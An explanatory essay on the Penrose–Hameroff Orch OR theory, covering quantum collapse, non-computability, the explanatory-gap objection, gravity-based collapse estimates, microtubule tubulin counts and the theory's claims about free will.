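# Quantum collapse, free will and experience in the Penrose–Hameroff Orch OR theory, and the explanatory-gap objection

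## Collapse, chance, non-computability and the explanatory gap

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), a theory of consciousness, in the 1990s. It holds that consciousness arises inside neurons, in hollow protein tubes called microtubules that help organise the cell. It proposes that quantum states in these tubes carry out computations, and that each computation ends in a collapse, a physical event that is a moment of experience. Penrose adds that no algorithm could reproduce how a collapse selects its outcome, and Hameroff has argued that this makes room for free will.

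The theory has critics in physics, biology and mathematical logic. The main philosophical objection is that someone could accept all the theory's physical claims and still ask why a collapse should feel like anything. Understanding the dispute requires a few ideas from quantum mechanics, one from the theory of computation and one from the philosophy of mind.

### Superposition and collapse

Every electron has spin, a built-in direction of sorts. A detector that tests spin along the vertical axis gives one of two readings, "up" or "down", and never anything in between. Before a test, though, the electron can be in a state that combines the two, which physicists write as

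w·(up) + z·(down)

where w and z are complex numbers (numbers that may contain a multiple of the square root of −1). Such a combination is a superposition. The principle reaches far beyond spin: Penrose (1990) states it for any two possible states of a system, and illustrates it with a particle that is in two places at once. Only the ratio of w to z matters physically.

Turning a spin detector on its side distinguishes a superposition of up and down from a spin that is definitely one or the other but unknown. Electrons in the equal superposition up + down then always read "right", and those in up − down always read "left". A beam in which half the electrons were up and half were down would give "right" and "left" equally often.

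Under the Born rule, the chances of measuring "up" and "down" are proportional to the squared moduli of w and z, where a number's modulus is its distance from zero. If w = 0.6 and z = 0.8, the chance of "up" is 0.36 and the chance of "down" is 0.64, so about 3,600 of 10,000 electrons in that state will be measured as "up". The rule gives only probabilities for any single electron. Once an electron is measured as "up", a second vertical test straight afterwards gives "up" again, so the superposition has gone. Physicists call this change collapse, or reduction of the quantum state.

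Quantum mechanics thus contains two rules for how a state changes, which Penrose labels U and R. Under U, the Schrödinger equation, the state evolves smoothly and the present fixes every later state. Under R, or collapse, the state jumps and chance enters. A problem arises because the detector is itself made of atoms, which ought to obey U. For the electron and detector together, the Schrödinger equation yields a superposition of "electron up, detector showing up" and "electron down, detector showing down", but nobody has ever seen a detector in that condition. The measurement problem is the question of how one definite reading comes about when the equation never selects one. Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, treats this as a plain contradiction inside the theory, since R violates U almost whenever it occurs.

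Physicists have proposed several solutions. Followers of Hugh Everett keep U without exception and accept that both readings occur, each in its own branch of reality. Others take the quantum state to describe an observer's information instead of the world. Others point to decoherence, the loss of usable superposition when a system interacts with its surroundings. Decoherence explains why nobody can detect the combined state of a detector, though the equation still contains both readings. Eugene Wigner suggested that the superposition principle fails for conscious beings. Penrose rejects this because a planet without life would then sit in a superposition of many weathers. He proposes changing physics itself, so that collapse is a real event that needs no observer and happens when the gravitational difference between the superposed states reaches a threshold. This is objective reduction, the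 "OR" in the theory's name. Penrose conceded in 1990 that most physicists apparently saw no need for a new theory here. Orch OR is easy to confuse with Wigner's idea, but it makes consciousness depend on collapse, whereas Wigner gave consciousness a part in causing it.

### Three boxes that show "left" or "right"

If collapse is a real event, one can ask what determines its outcome. In textbook quantum mechanics, the outcome is a matter of chance. Penrose proposes that in the brain a "subtle non-computational decision" replaces chance. Three imaginary boxes help make this phrase more precise. Each has a screen that shows "left" or "right" once a minute forever.

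The *rule box* works through the binary digits of π and shows "left" for 0 and "right" for 1. The output looks patternless, and Calude and Svozil remark in *Quantum randomness and value indefiniteness* that, for practical purposes, a stretch of these digits from far along the expansion would pass for a series of quantum coin tosses. But the output is computable, because a short program can print as many digits as anyone wants. Chaotic systems such as the weather are probably computable too. Forecasts fail because tiny initial differences grow into huge ones, but Penrose regards such systems as normally computable in principle.

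The *decay box* holds a single radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute and replaces it every minute. Its screen shows "left" if the atom decayed and "right" if it did not. On the standard view, nothing in the atom or its past determines which result appears. Calude and Svozil assume two conditions for quantum randomness: both results are equally likely, and each is independent of everything before and after it. An ideal decay box meets both. The box is indeterministic, meaning that the past and the laws of nature do not fix a single future.

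The *halting box* depends on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing had exactly defined an algorithm (a step-by-step mechanical procedure), and the result concerns whether one algorithm could determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Some cases are easy. A program that only prints one word will halt. A program that searches for a whole number that is not the sum of four squares will never halt, because Lagrange proved that there is no such number.

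No algorithm covers every case. Chaitin (2006) sketches the proof in *The Halting Probability Omega*. It assumes that such an algorithm exists and derives a contradiction. We number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and build a string of digits. For each n, we use the algorithm to check whether program n ever prints an nth digit. If it does, we run it until the digit appears and write down a different one. If it does not, we write 0. The finished string differs from the output of every program in at least one place. But this procedure would itself be a program, so the string would also be the output of a program on the list. This contradiction shows that the algorithm cannot exist.

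Suppose the halting box shows "left" in minute n if program n halts and "right" if it runs for ever. Every entry is definite because each program either halts or does not, but no algorithm can produce the whole sequence, even with unlimited time and memory. Penrose noted in 1990 that quantum computers can be faster at some tasks but perform no non-computable operations, so they cannot produce it either. Quantum computation in microtubules would therefore not by itself take the brain beyond algorithms, and Penrose has to look for non-computability in the collapse that ends the computation.

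The halting sequence is not random either. Its first 1,000 entries can be worked out from the number of the first 1,000 programs that halt. If that number is 612, one can run all the programs side by side until 612 have stopped, and the other 388 never will. Writing down a number up to 1,000 takes about ten binary digits, so ten digits yield a thousand entries. In general, according to Chaitin, N entries require about log₂ N digits. A thousand results from the decay box can almost never be compressed this much. Calude and Svozil also point out that a program can get infinitely many entries of the halting sequence right, for instance by constructing endless programs that plainly halt. They argue that any program can get only finitely many entries of a quantum random sequence right.

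Penrose is therefore after something more specific than non-computability. Computable sequences are so rare among all possible ones that an endless run of fair coin tosses has probability zero of matching any of them, and the decay box is almost certainly non-computable too. The halting box differs because a mathematical fact determines every entry, yet no algorithm can produce them all.

Non-computability does not require indeterminism. A world could have a law under which "left" appears in minute n exactly when program n halts. The past and the laws would then fix one future, which no computer could forecast. *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018) discusses a less artificial case, involving two computers in a curved spacetime of a sort that general relativity permits. One computer can run forever, yet its whole run lies in the other's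 past after a single hour on the other's clock. The observing computer writes 0, for "never halts", and passes the program to its partner, which runs it and sends a signal only if it halts. If a signal arrives, the observing computer changes the 0 to 1. After an hour, the digit shows whether the program halts. Copeland and colleagues count the arrangement as deterministic because its laws contain no random element. Physicists dispute whether anything like it could exist, and Copeland and colleagues know of no evidence that any physical process is non-computable.

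A non-computable universe could still be deterministic, with every choice fixed from the beginning, and Penrose had already considered this combination. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) quotes a passage from his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind* about "strong determinism", the idea that a precise mathematical scheme fixes the whole history of the universe. Penrose thought such a scheme would probably have to be non-algorithmic, because otherwise a person could in principle calculate their own next act and then do something else. He ends the passage "somewhat uneasy" about this solution.

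Only a rule that covers infinitely many cases can be non-computable. As Penrose explains, for any one program there is trivially a correct algorithm for deciding whether it halts. It is either the one that just prints "yes, it halts" or the one that just prints "no", and the difficulty is knowing which. A program could likewise store any finite run of entries as a list. So neither a single collapse nor all the choices of one lifetime, taken as a finite list, can be non-computable, though a general law that covers them can be.

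### Experience and the explanatory gap

The word "consciousness" refers to several things, which the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished in his 1995 paper *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. His "easy problems" include explaining how a brain discriminates stimuli, integrates information, reports its own states, focuses attention, controls behaviour deliberately, and differs between waking and sleep. Chalmers calls them easy because each concerns the performance of a function, and a scientist explains a function by specifying a mechanism that performs it. He still expects the details to take a century or two.

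The hard problem is experience, which Chalmers describes with a phrase the philosopher Thomas Nagel used in 1974: there is something it is like to be a conscious organism. The phrase means that a toothache, for example, has a felt side for the person who has it, not that it resembles something else. Seeing red and smelling mothballs also have a felt side, while an object such as a mothball presumably has no experience.

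Chalmers uses a contrast with genes to argue that experience differs from the easy problems. Once biologists had shown how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, nobody could sensibly object that they had still not explained how DNA is a gene, because being a gene just is doing that job. But if neuroscientists completely explained how a brain discriminates, integrates and reports information about a red light, someone could still sensibly ask why red also looks like something. Chalmers calls this missing step between an account of the functions and an account of experience the "explanatory gap", a term the philosopher Joseph Levine introduced in 1983.

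Chalmers applies the test to Francis Crick and Christof Koch's proposal that electrical oscillations in the cortex, at 35 to 75 cycles per second, are the basis of consciousness. On their account, the oscillations bind separate pieces of information, such as an object's colour and shape, into one. Chalmers grants that the proposal might be correct, and that it would then explain binding and perhaps working memory. But it would not explain why binding comes with any experience. The theory just assumes that it does. He makes a similar objection to theories that appeal to quantum processes.

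Chalmers accepts that experience arises from a physical basis and allows that it may play an important cognitive role. He argues only that an account of that role would not by itself explain the experience. Physicalists can therefore reply that the gap lies in present understanding and not in nature.

### What "explaining free will" can mean

Similar care helps with free will, because "explaining" it can mean answering any of three questions. A woman in a café, for instance, might hesitate between tea and coffee and then order tea.

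The *production* question is which events in her brain produced the order, and whether they had to produce it. The answer would differ depending on whether she had a rule box, a decay box or a halting box in her head. The *control* question is whether she controlled the outcome, so that it depended on her reasons, memories and preferences and would have changed had they been different. If a decay box in her motor cortex had settled the matter, we might have a complete causal account of the choice, but she would still seem to have had little to do with it. The *feel* question is why deciding comes with a sense of weighing options and settling on one, when the same movements might have happened without any such sense.

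Chalmers counts the deliberate control of behaviour among the easy problems, so on his view a mechanism that made an agent's behaviour respond to her reasons would explain control. Philosophers who think freedom requires more than a well-built mechanism will disagree. The feel of choosing is an instance of the hard problem, and explaining how a choice is produced or controlled does not automatically explain that feel. A non-computable law of collapse primarily addresses how the choice is produced.

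### From 1989 to 1996

Penrose approached consciousness through mathematics. *The Emperor's New Mind* argues from Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof that human understanding does more than follow algorithms. The known laws of physics seemed computable to Penrose, so he concluded that the non-computable ingredient must lie where those laws were incomplete. The unexplained step from U to R was the obvious place. The 1990 summary of the book concludes that "mathematical precision does not imply computability".

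The book was much less definite about where in the brain this happens. The candidates in the summary are dendritic spines, not microtubules. These are small outgrowths through which neurons connect, and they can grow or shrink within seconds, changing the strength of a connection. Penrose imagined many patterns of growth in superposition until their gravitational difference forced one to emerge. He compared this with the growth of quasicrystals, solids whose atomic arrangement seems to need coordination over long distances. The same summary calls the brain too "hot" to preserve quantum coherence for an appreciable time, which is still the most common physical objection to Orch OR.

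*Orch OR*, Hameroff's retrospective account, traces his interest in microtubules to a cancer laboratory in the early 1970s and to their role in pulling chromosomes apart when a cell divides. The microtubules seemed to act with purpose, which suggested to him that their protein lattice might process information. Training in anaesthesiology at the University of Arizona gave him a second interest, in how anaesthetic gases remove consciousness while much other brain activity continues. By the 1980s he was describing microtubules as molecular computers, and in 1987 he published the book *Ultimate Computing*. When someone then asked how this information processing would explain consciousness, Hameroff had no answer, and the questioner recommended Penrose's book.

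Penrose had no convincing structure in the brain to host the physical event he proposed, and Hameroff, who had microtubules as a candidate, had no explanation of why their activity should be conscious. By Hameroff's account, Penrose agreed when they met that microtubules fitted. Hameroff remembers Penrose's 1989 book as offering a solution to both the measurement problem and the hard problem. But Penrose's argument there was chiefly that conscious thought can do things computation cannot, and in the 2012 foreword he disclaims any knowledge of what consciousness actually is.

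Penrose's second book on the subject, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), gave microtubules a central role. Penrose and Hameroff's joint paper, *Conscious Events as Orchestrated Space-Time Selections*, appeared in 1996 in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published Chalmers's paper on the hard problem the year before.

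## How Orch OR describes a conscious moment

Hameroff and Penrose have revised their theory several times since 1996. Their fullest joint account, the long review *Consciousness in the universe* (2014), describes a conscious moment as the end of a process that starts with ordinary signals between neurons and finishes with those neurons firing or staying silent. The start and finish are mostly textbook neuroscience, and the quantum part happens in between, inside the cells.

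### From synapse to firing

A neuron receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals out along a single fibre, the axon. Incoming signals arrive at junctions called synapses, where they raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane. The dendrites and cell body combine these changes, a phase called integration. If the total reaches a threshold where the axon begins, the neuron fires, sending an electrical pulse to the next cells. In Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's standard model, the same inputs always give the same result.

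Hameroff and Penrose link consciousness to integration and hold that firing carries the results of integration to the rest of the brain. One of their reasons is that anaesthetics remove consciousness by acting on dendrites and cell bodies, with little effect on an axon's ability to fire. They also cite recordings by Naundorf and colleagues from the cortex of awake animals, in which the voltage needed for firing varied a good deal from one pulse to the next. Something besides the summed voltage seemed to affect firing, and Hameroff and Penrose suggest that it is the state of the microtubules. The recordings show only that the threshold varies and are not specific evidence for microtubules.

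A microtubule is about 25 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide, and its wall usually consists of 13 columns of tubulin. A neuron contains roughly a billion tubulins. In dendrites and cell bodies, the microtubules are short and point in both directions, and other proteins link them into networks. They can last indefinitely because mature neurons do not divide, so they never need to take their microtubules apart to separate chromosomes. Orch OR adds quantum mechanics to Hameroff's earlier idea of a molecular computer in which each tubulin switched between two states, like a bit, and influenced its neighbours, so that patterns moved through the lattice.

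One of the authors' examples is the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces. On their account, seeing it would go roughly like this:

1. **Input.** Signals from the eyes reach synapses in the visual cortex and other areas. Calcium enters the cell at an active synapse and switches on an enzyme that can attach phosphate groups to nearby tubulins. These marks, together with memory already stored in the microtubules, set the starting state.
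2. **Superposition.** For a short time the microtubules are isolated from their surroundings. Their tubulins enter superpositions of both states, which makes each one a quantum bit, or qubit. The patterns for "vase" and "faces" coexist, and the viewer is not yet conscious of either.
3. **Entanglement.** Entangled objects share one quantum state, so that none of them has a complete state of its own. Tubulins become entangled within a neuron, and then with tubulins in neighbouring neurons through gap junctions, small channels that join the insides of two cells.
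4. **Growth.** The shared state evolves under the Schrödinger equation, and the amount of mass in superposition increases.
5. **Collapse.** At a threshold set by gravity, the whole state collapses at once. Every tubulin takes a definite state, and the viewer sees, say, a vase.
6. **Output.** The selected tubulin states affect whether each neuron fires, and also adjust the strength of synapses. The viewer might say "a vase".

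The result sets the starting conditions for the next round. Isolated quantum phases alternate with phases in which the microtubules interact normally with the rest of the cell, letting information in and out. Penrose proposes that a non-computable influence, rather than chance, determines the outcome of the collapse in step 5.

In the theory, entanglement between neurons brings enough mass into the superposition to reach the threshold quickly, and it is also supposed to explain why colour, shape and sound belong to a single experience. Hameroff (2012), in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, adds that only one conscious process normally runs in a brain at a time. It occupies the largest and fastest-growing web of neurons with open gap junctions, which can move around the brain as the junctions open and close. Smaller superpositions outside this web may collapse at random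 or feed into a later moment.

Two steps in this sequence have especially weak support. Hameroff and Penrose list quantum tunnelling across gap junctions among their untested predictions, although they suggest that microtubules in separate neurons might become entangled without such tunnelling. They also leave open exactly how a tubulin's state would shift the firing threshold.

### Why gravity would limit a superposition

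The threshold in step 5 comes from Penrose's work on a clash between quantum mechanics and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In general relativity, every mass slightly curves the space and time around it, so a speck of dust in one place corresponds to a different space-time geometry than the same speck a little to the left. Penrose reasons that if the speck is in a superposition of the two positions, the two geometries are in superposition as well.

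This makes it hard to say what the passing of time means for the speck. In quantum mechanics, a state has a definite energy only if it stays essentially the same as time passes. Each geometry has its own notion of moving forward in time while staying in place. But general relativity offers no exact way of matching the points of one geometry to the points of the other, so the superposition has no single notion of this kind. *Causality as a guiding principle for physics beyond General Relativity* (2025) restates Penrose's conclusion: if time evolution is uncertain, energy must be uncertain too. Physicists already know that unstable particles have an uncertain energy, and that the greater the uncertainty, the sooner the particle decays. Penrose applies the same relation to the superposition:

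E = ħ/t

Here t is the time the superposition lasts, in seconds, and ħ ("h-bar") is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E is the uncertainty in energy, in joules, which Penrose identifies with the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. If the arrangements are the same object in two places, E is the energy needed to pull two coinciding copies of the object apart to that separation against their mutual gravity. More mass or a wider separation means a larger E and a shorter t.

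The physicist Lajos Diósi had published the same formula in the 1980s, so physicists speak of the Diósi–Penrose model. Diósi (2021), in *On the conjectured gravity-related collapse rate E_Δ/ħ of massive quantum superpositions*, outlines how Penrose calculates the self-energy from the mismatched geometries. At each point in space, Penrose works out how fast a dropped object would accelerate with the speck in its first position, and then with the speck in its second. He squares the difference and adds up the results over all of space. By Newton's law of gravity, this total is proportional to the self-energy.

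In *Exploring the unification of quantum theory and general relativity*, Howl, Penrose and Fuentes (2018) arrive at the same calculation from the equivalence principle, which implies that someone in free fall feels no gravity. One can describe a quantum experiment from the laboratory or from a freely falling frame, and with a single gravitational field the choice makes no practical difference. When a nearby rock is in two places at once, there are two gravitational fields and so two free-falling descriptions. Howl and colleagues argue that these are strictly incompatible, and that the conflict grows with time until the rock has to be in one place or the other. Electromagnetism has no equivalence principle, so electric and magnetic fields add nothing to E.

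The formula gives very different lifetimes for different objects. For a uniform ball of mass M and radius R, superposed in two places far apart, E is 6GM²/5R, where G is Newton's gravitational constant. A ball one micrometre in radius with a mass of 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms would stay in superposition for about a hundredth of a second. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a lone electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years, while a ten-kilogram cat would collapse in less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds.

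Nobody has derived the formula from a complete theory, and its critics focus on the comparison with unstable particles. *Does gravity induce wavefunction collapse?* (2013) argues that the comparison fails because an unstable particle exists in one definite space-time, where time is well defined. Its energy is uncertain for a different reason, so we can't infer anything about superposed geometries from its decay. This seems a serious objection to treating the argument as a derivation. Howl and colleagues accept that quantum theory alone cannot yield the decay, and assume there is a deeper theory that can. Diósi supports the formula but objects to the free-fall argument. He thinks the troublesome difference between the two descriptions comes simply from the kinetic energy that a falling object has as seen from the ground.

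Diósi derives the formula without the particle comparison. He finds a limit on how precisely quantum objects can measure a gravitational field and treats it as a real fuzziness in the field, which would destroy superpositions of large masses. That two different arguments lead to the same formula gives it some support. But Diósi notes that both rely on dimensional reasoning, which fixes how the quantities combine but not the numerical constant, and that it remains to be seen whether the two arguments are compatible. He and Penrose also disagree about the collapse itself, which is gradual for Diósi and instantaneous for Penrose.

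### Is t a deadline or an average?

Hameroff and Penrose's review calls t "a kind of average time" and compares it to the half-life of a radioactive atom. The moment at which any particular superposition collapses is random. Howl and colleagues put this mathematically by assuming that collapse, like radioactive decay, has no memory: a superposition that has already lasted a while is no more likely to collapse in the next instant than a new one. The chance of surviving beyond a time T is then e^(−T/t). With t at 25 milliseconds, about 18 per cent of superpositions would collapse within 5 milliseconds, 37 per cent would last longer than 25, and roughly one in seven would last longer than 50. (Half of them would be gone after about 17 milliseconds, so t is strictly the average lifetime and not the half-life.)

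Hameroff's 2012 paper treats t more like a fixed time. E grows during integration until it meets the threshold, and collapse then occurs "at t = 25 ms". The diagrams in the joint review show the same steady rise in E, although the accompanying text says t is only an average.

These two pictures do not fit together easily. The exponential rule applies to a superposition whose E stays fixed, whereas in the brain E is supposed to grow. One could combine them by letting the chance of collapse at each instant rise with E. Collapse would then become more likely towards the end of integration, but its timing would still be random, which makes it harder to match with regular brain rhythms.

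### Counting the tubulins

Orch OR's best-known figure is 2 × 10¹⁰, the number of tubulins that take part in a conscious moment. Hameroff (2014), in *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'*, recalls working it out with Penrose's equations after he and Penrose visited the Grand Canyon in 1994. They began by setting t, the length of the moment, to 25 milliseconds, to match a prominent rhythm of 40 cycles per second in the brain's electrical activity. McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, stresses that this value is stipulated, so the calculation shows how much material the theory needs for a moment of that length but does not predict the length.

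Dividing ħ by 0.025 seconds gives E ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules, about a trillion times smaller than the energy of random molecular motion at body temperature, which is around 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (One passage of the review gives E as roughly 10⁻²⁹ joules, which does not agree with the review's own formula.) Tuszynski and colleagues asked how such a small energy could influence a protein. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E is an uncertainty that only sets the superposition's lifetime and does not exert a force. They add that it has to be tiny because a large value would conflict with the conservation of energy.

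The next step is to ask how much E each tubulin contributes, and this depends on what one takes to be in two places. Hameroff and Penrose considered three possibilities:

- the whole protein, treated as a smooth lump and shifted by about a nanometre;
- each atomic nucleus in the protein, shifted by about its own width, a few femtometres (millionths of a nanometre);
- each proton and neutron inside the nuclei, shifted by about one femtometre.

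The self-energy of a lump rises with the square of its mass and falls as the lump gets bigger. The protein has a lot of mass, but it is spread over a region about a million times wider than a nucleus. Protons and neutrons are more compact than a nucleus, but each has only a twelfth of the mass of a carbon nucleus, which lowers E more than the smaller size raises it. The nuclei therefore give the largest E, and the published figure is based on them.

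The review estimates the energy for one carbon nucleus as Gm²/a, where m is the mass of the nucleus and a is its radius, taken as 2.5 femtometres. This comes to about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so reaching 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules takes 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei, or 20,000 for each of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. A tubulin weighs only about as much as 9,000 carbon atoms, so the estimate seems to be off by a factor of about two. This is not damaging, as the authors call their numbers "extremely rough".

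The estimate's assumption that each nucleus is a compact ball with a sharp position matters much more. Hameroff and Penrose point out that in most materials the quantum state of a nucleus spreads over a considerable region, and that nobody knows to what extent this applies in a microtubule. Spreading the mass out lowers E per tubulin, so many more tubulins have to take part.

Under the same assumptions, the number of tubulins is inversely proportional to t. The authors give tubulin figures for 500 and 25 milliseconds, and the other two rows below follow by proportion. The last column uses their guess that 0.1 per cent of a neuron's billion tubulins take part.

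| Average lifetime t | E = ħ/t (joules) | Tubulins | Neurons at 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | 2.1 × 10⁻³⁴ | 10⁹ | 1,000 |
| 25 milliseconds | 4.2 × 10⁻³³ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 20,000 |
| 12.5 milliseconds | 8.4 × 10⁻³³ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 40,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ seconds | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

Hameroff was pleased with the figure of 20,000 neurons, because Crick and Koch and others had estimated that a conscious state involves tens of thousands. But according to Hameroff's memoir, the 0.1 per cent came from Penrose's remark that superconductors have only about that fraction of their components in quantum states. It has no basis in measurements of neurons. At 1 per cent the answer would be 2,000 neurons, and at 0.01 per cent, 200,000. The agreement shows little more than that the theory can be made to fit a plausible size of neural assembly.

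### What "orchestrated" adds

On Penrose's view, most objective reductions have nothing to do with brains. A typical quantum system soon becomes entangled with the air, water or other matter around it, and most of the displaced mass is then in the surroundings. The surroundings collapse, and the small system collapses with them. Because the surroundings are disordered, the outcome is effectively random and looks exactly like collapse in ordinary quantum mechanics.

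Such an event is *orchestrated* if it meets two further conditions. The superposition must be organised so that it carries information relevant to the organism and can process it, and it must stay isolated from its random surroundings until it reaches the threshold through its own mass. Hameroff and Penrose say that only then could a non-random influence on the outcome become apparent and a recognisably conscious moment occur. On their view, collapses that fail these conditions have at most a "proto-conscious" quality without meaning or thought.

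Hameroff suggested to Penrose that the proteins attached to microtubules pass on synaptic inputs and tune the quantum states, much as frets tune a guitar string. When Penrose asked what they should call the process, Hameroff proposed another musical term, "orchestration". The term covers most of what the biology contributes to the theory: the inputs, the memory, the connections between microtubules and the shielding against decoherence.

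### Forty moments a second

An electroencephalogram (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record rhythms in the brain's electrical activity. Rhythms between about 30 and 90 cycles per second are called gamma waves, and in gamma synchrony, distant brain regions oscillate in step at such a rate. Hameroff and Penrose regard gamma synchrony as the best measurable correlate of consciousness. Hameroff reports that in surgical patients, synchrony between the front and back of the cortex vanishes as they lose consciousness and returns when they wake. Gamma waves also come from dendrites and cell bodies and appear to depend on gap junctions, as Orch OR requires.

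Orch OR also treats experience as a series of separate moments, like the frames of a film. Hameroff and Penrose cite the psychologist John Stroud's theory of "perceptual moments" and Buddhist texts that count 6,480,000 moments in a day, or 75 a second. If each moment is a collapse and there are 40 a second, then t should be about 25 milliseconds. Hameroff also proposes that the intensity of an experience is proportional to E. Tibetan monks who show strong gamma waves at 80 cycles per second while meditating would then have shorter, more frequent and more intense moments. By a simple calculation, each of these moments would have to involve twice as much of the brain. The review adds that √2 times as much might be enough if all the mass moves together, because E then grows with the square of the mass.

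By 2014 Penrose and Hameroff had recognised the problem with random lifetimes. Collapses that occur at random around an average of 25 milliseconds would come at "distinctly irregular intervals", which made it hard to see how they could produce a fairly steady rhythm of 40 cycles per second.

They answered by bringing in beats. Two tuning forks at 440 and 444 cycles per second, sounded together, throb four times a second. Quantum states also oscillate, at a rate proportional to their energy, so a superposition of two states with slightly different energies throbs at the difference between their rates. Microtubule vibrations at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles per second would give a beat of 40 cycles per second. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that in such cases a collapse leaves an ordinary oscillation at the beat frequency and settles only its phase, the point it has reached in its cycle, rather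 than selecting one of two positions. Individual collapses could then come at irregular times without disturbing the rhythm, like violinists who play the same note slightly out of step.

This would greatly reduce the isolation the theory requires, because the quantum state would have to survive for only about a ten-millionth of a second or less, instead of 25 milliseconds. But much more matter would have to take part. According to the review, if t is 10⁻⁸ seconds, about a billion neurons would be needed, or one per cent of the brain. The table above gives 50 billion, about half the brain, if 0.1 per cent of the tubulins in each neuron contribute. The review's figure would require about 5 per cent of them to contribute.

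The change also makes the central claim less clear. Each collapse was one conscious moment in the earlier version. In the newer version, collapses could happen millions of times a second, and Hameroff and Penrose suggest in their review that the much slower beats "might then constitute conscious moments". This is a somewhat different proposal, because a beat is a pattern over time and a collapse is a single event. They call the idea tentative and keep the older scheme alongside it.

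### What the tubulin bit is made of

Hameroff and Penrose have also changed their minds about which two states a tubulin can be in. In the first versions, the protein bent between two shapes. London forces, which are weak electrical attractions between electron clouds, were supposed to drive the bending by acting between ring-shaped groups of atoms inside tubulin whose electrons are mobile.

McKemmish and colleagues objected that bending on this scale would consume far too much energy and release far too much heat. Hameroff and Penrose agreed, but answered that Orch OR never needed the bending, that their calculations had always used much smaller movements, and that their early illustrations were "unintentionally, misleading". *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) describes a shift from superposed shapes to superposed dipoles. An electric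 dipole is a separation of positive and negative charge, and here the two states correspond to the electron clouds leaning one way or the other. Alternatively, a whole chain of tubulins could serve as a single qubit, because the rings seem to line up along spiral paths around the microtubule and the dipoles along a path could point "up" or "down". Each qubit then uses many tubulins, so the microtubule holds less information, but Hameroff expects it to be more robust.

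Electrons are so light that moving them contributes almost nothing to E. The electric version therefore relies on the recoil of nearby nuclei, which should move a few femtometres, about the width of a nucleus, when an electron cloud shifts by a nanometre. The tubulin calculation uses this recoil distance.

In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose came to favour magnetic dipoles, which arise from the spin of electrons and perhaps of nuclei. Spin is attractive because it is quantum mechanical by nature and nuclear spins can stay isolated for long periods. But flipping a spin does not obviously move any mass, and the gravitational formula depends on mass being in two places. Hameroff and Penrose admit that the effect of spin on the position of nuclei is "less clear". The tubulin numbers therefore apply only to the electric version, and the spin version has no comparable calculation yet. Hameroff's more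 recent summary returns to electrical effects. It traces the quantum vibrations to dipoles that oscillate trillions of times a second among the rings, with slower rhythms building up from there.

### Neither materialism nor dualism

The 2014 review places Orch OR among three views of consciousness. On the materialist view, consciousness emerged when evolution produced sufficiently complex brains, and it has no special place in physics. On the dualist or spiritual view, consciousness is separate from physical action and outside science. Hameroff and Penrose put religious views, idealism and some forms of panpsychism (the view that all matter has consciousness) in this second group. On their own view, consciousness consists of physical events that have always occurred in the universe, under laws that physicists do not yet fully understand. Living things, they argue, evolved a way to organise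 these events and connect them to behaviour. They credit the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead with the general idea.

This is useful for understanding how the authors see their own position, but it is rather unfair to the alternatives. They write that materialists commonly treat consciousness as epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effects of its own. But a materialist who holds that a pain is identical to a certain brain process can answer that the pain has every effect the process has.

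Hameroff and Penrose make a stronger case when they separate their theory from Wigner's idea of collapse by a conscious observer. Koch and Hepp conflated the two in a 2006 thought experiment. A person uses one eye to look at a cat in a superposition of dead and alive, while a series of images distracts the other eye. Koch and Hepp asked where in the brain the collapse would happen. Hameroff and Penrose reply that the cat's superposition would have collapsed by itself long before anyone looked, because its two states differ so much in their arrangement of mass. Light from a cat that is already definitely dead or alive would then reach the viewer's eye, and a separate collapse in the viewer's microtubules would be the experience of seeing it.

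How that second collapse relates to the experience is less clear. In their reply to Koch and Hepp, Hameroff and Penrose write that "consciousness is the orchestrated quantum state reduction". Elsewhere in the same review, they say a collapse is "accompanied by" a conscious moment, or will "result in" one. These are different claims. If the collapse is the experience, it has nothing further to produce. If it accompanies or causes the experience, the two are distinct, and the theory needs a law that connects them.

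## How Orch OR is meant to secure free will

If a collapse in the microtubules is a conscious moment, and also helps determine whether neurons fire, then consciousness affects behaviour. In 2012 Hameroff used this idea to defend free will against three threats. The first is that nobody knows how a conscious self could act on its brain, and Hameroff proposes collapse as the mechanism. The second is that experiments appear to show the brain preparing an action before the person consciously decides on it. He replies that collapse can send quantum information back to a slightly earlier moment. The third is that if the brain works deterministically, then genes, history and surroundings fixed the decision in advance. He replies that a non-computable influence on the outcome of collapse frees the choice from algorithms.

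These replies address different questions about the woman in the café who hesitates between tea and coffee. The reply to determinism concerns how her brain produces her order. The replies about mechanism and timing concern whether she consciously controls it, which she cannot do if her conscious decision has no effect or comes too late. The timing experiments also involve the feeling of choosing, because participants report when they felt themselves decide.

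### An opening in the neuron

If a neuron's inputs fully determined when it fires, as in Hodgkin and Huxley's model, a conscious choice could not affect the firing. Hameroff thinks the variable firing thresholds that Naundorf and colleagues recorded leave room for such a choice. He calls whatever causes the variation an "x-factor" and considers it perfectly placed for free will. One candidate is the network of neurons joined by gap junctions, which could pool their inputs. But Hameroff and Penrose point out that a contribution through the membranes would show up in the measured voltage, which does not predict the variation. They conclude that the x-factor probably lies inside the cells.

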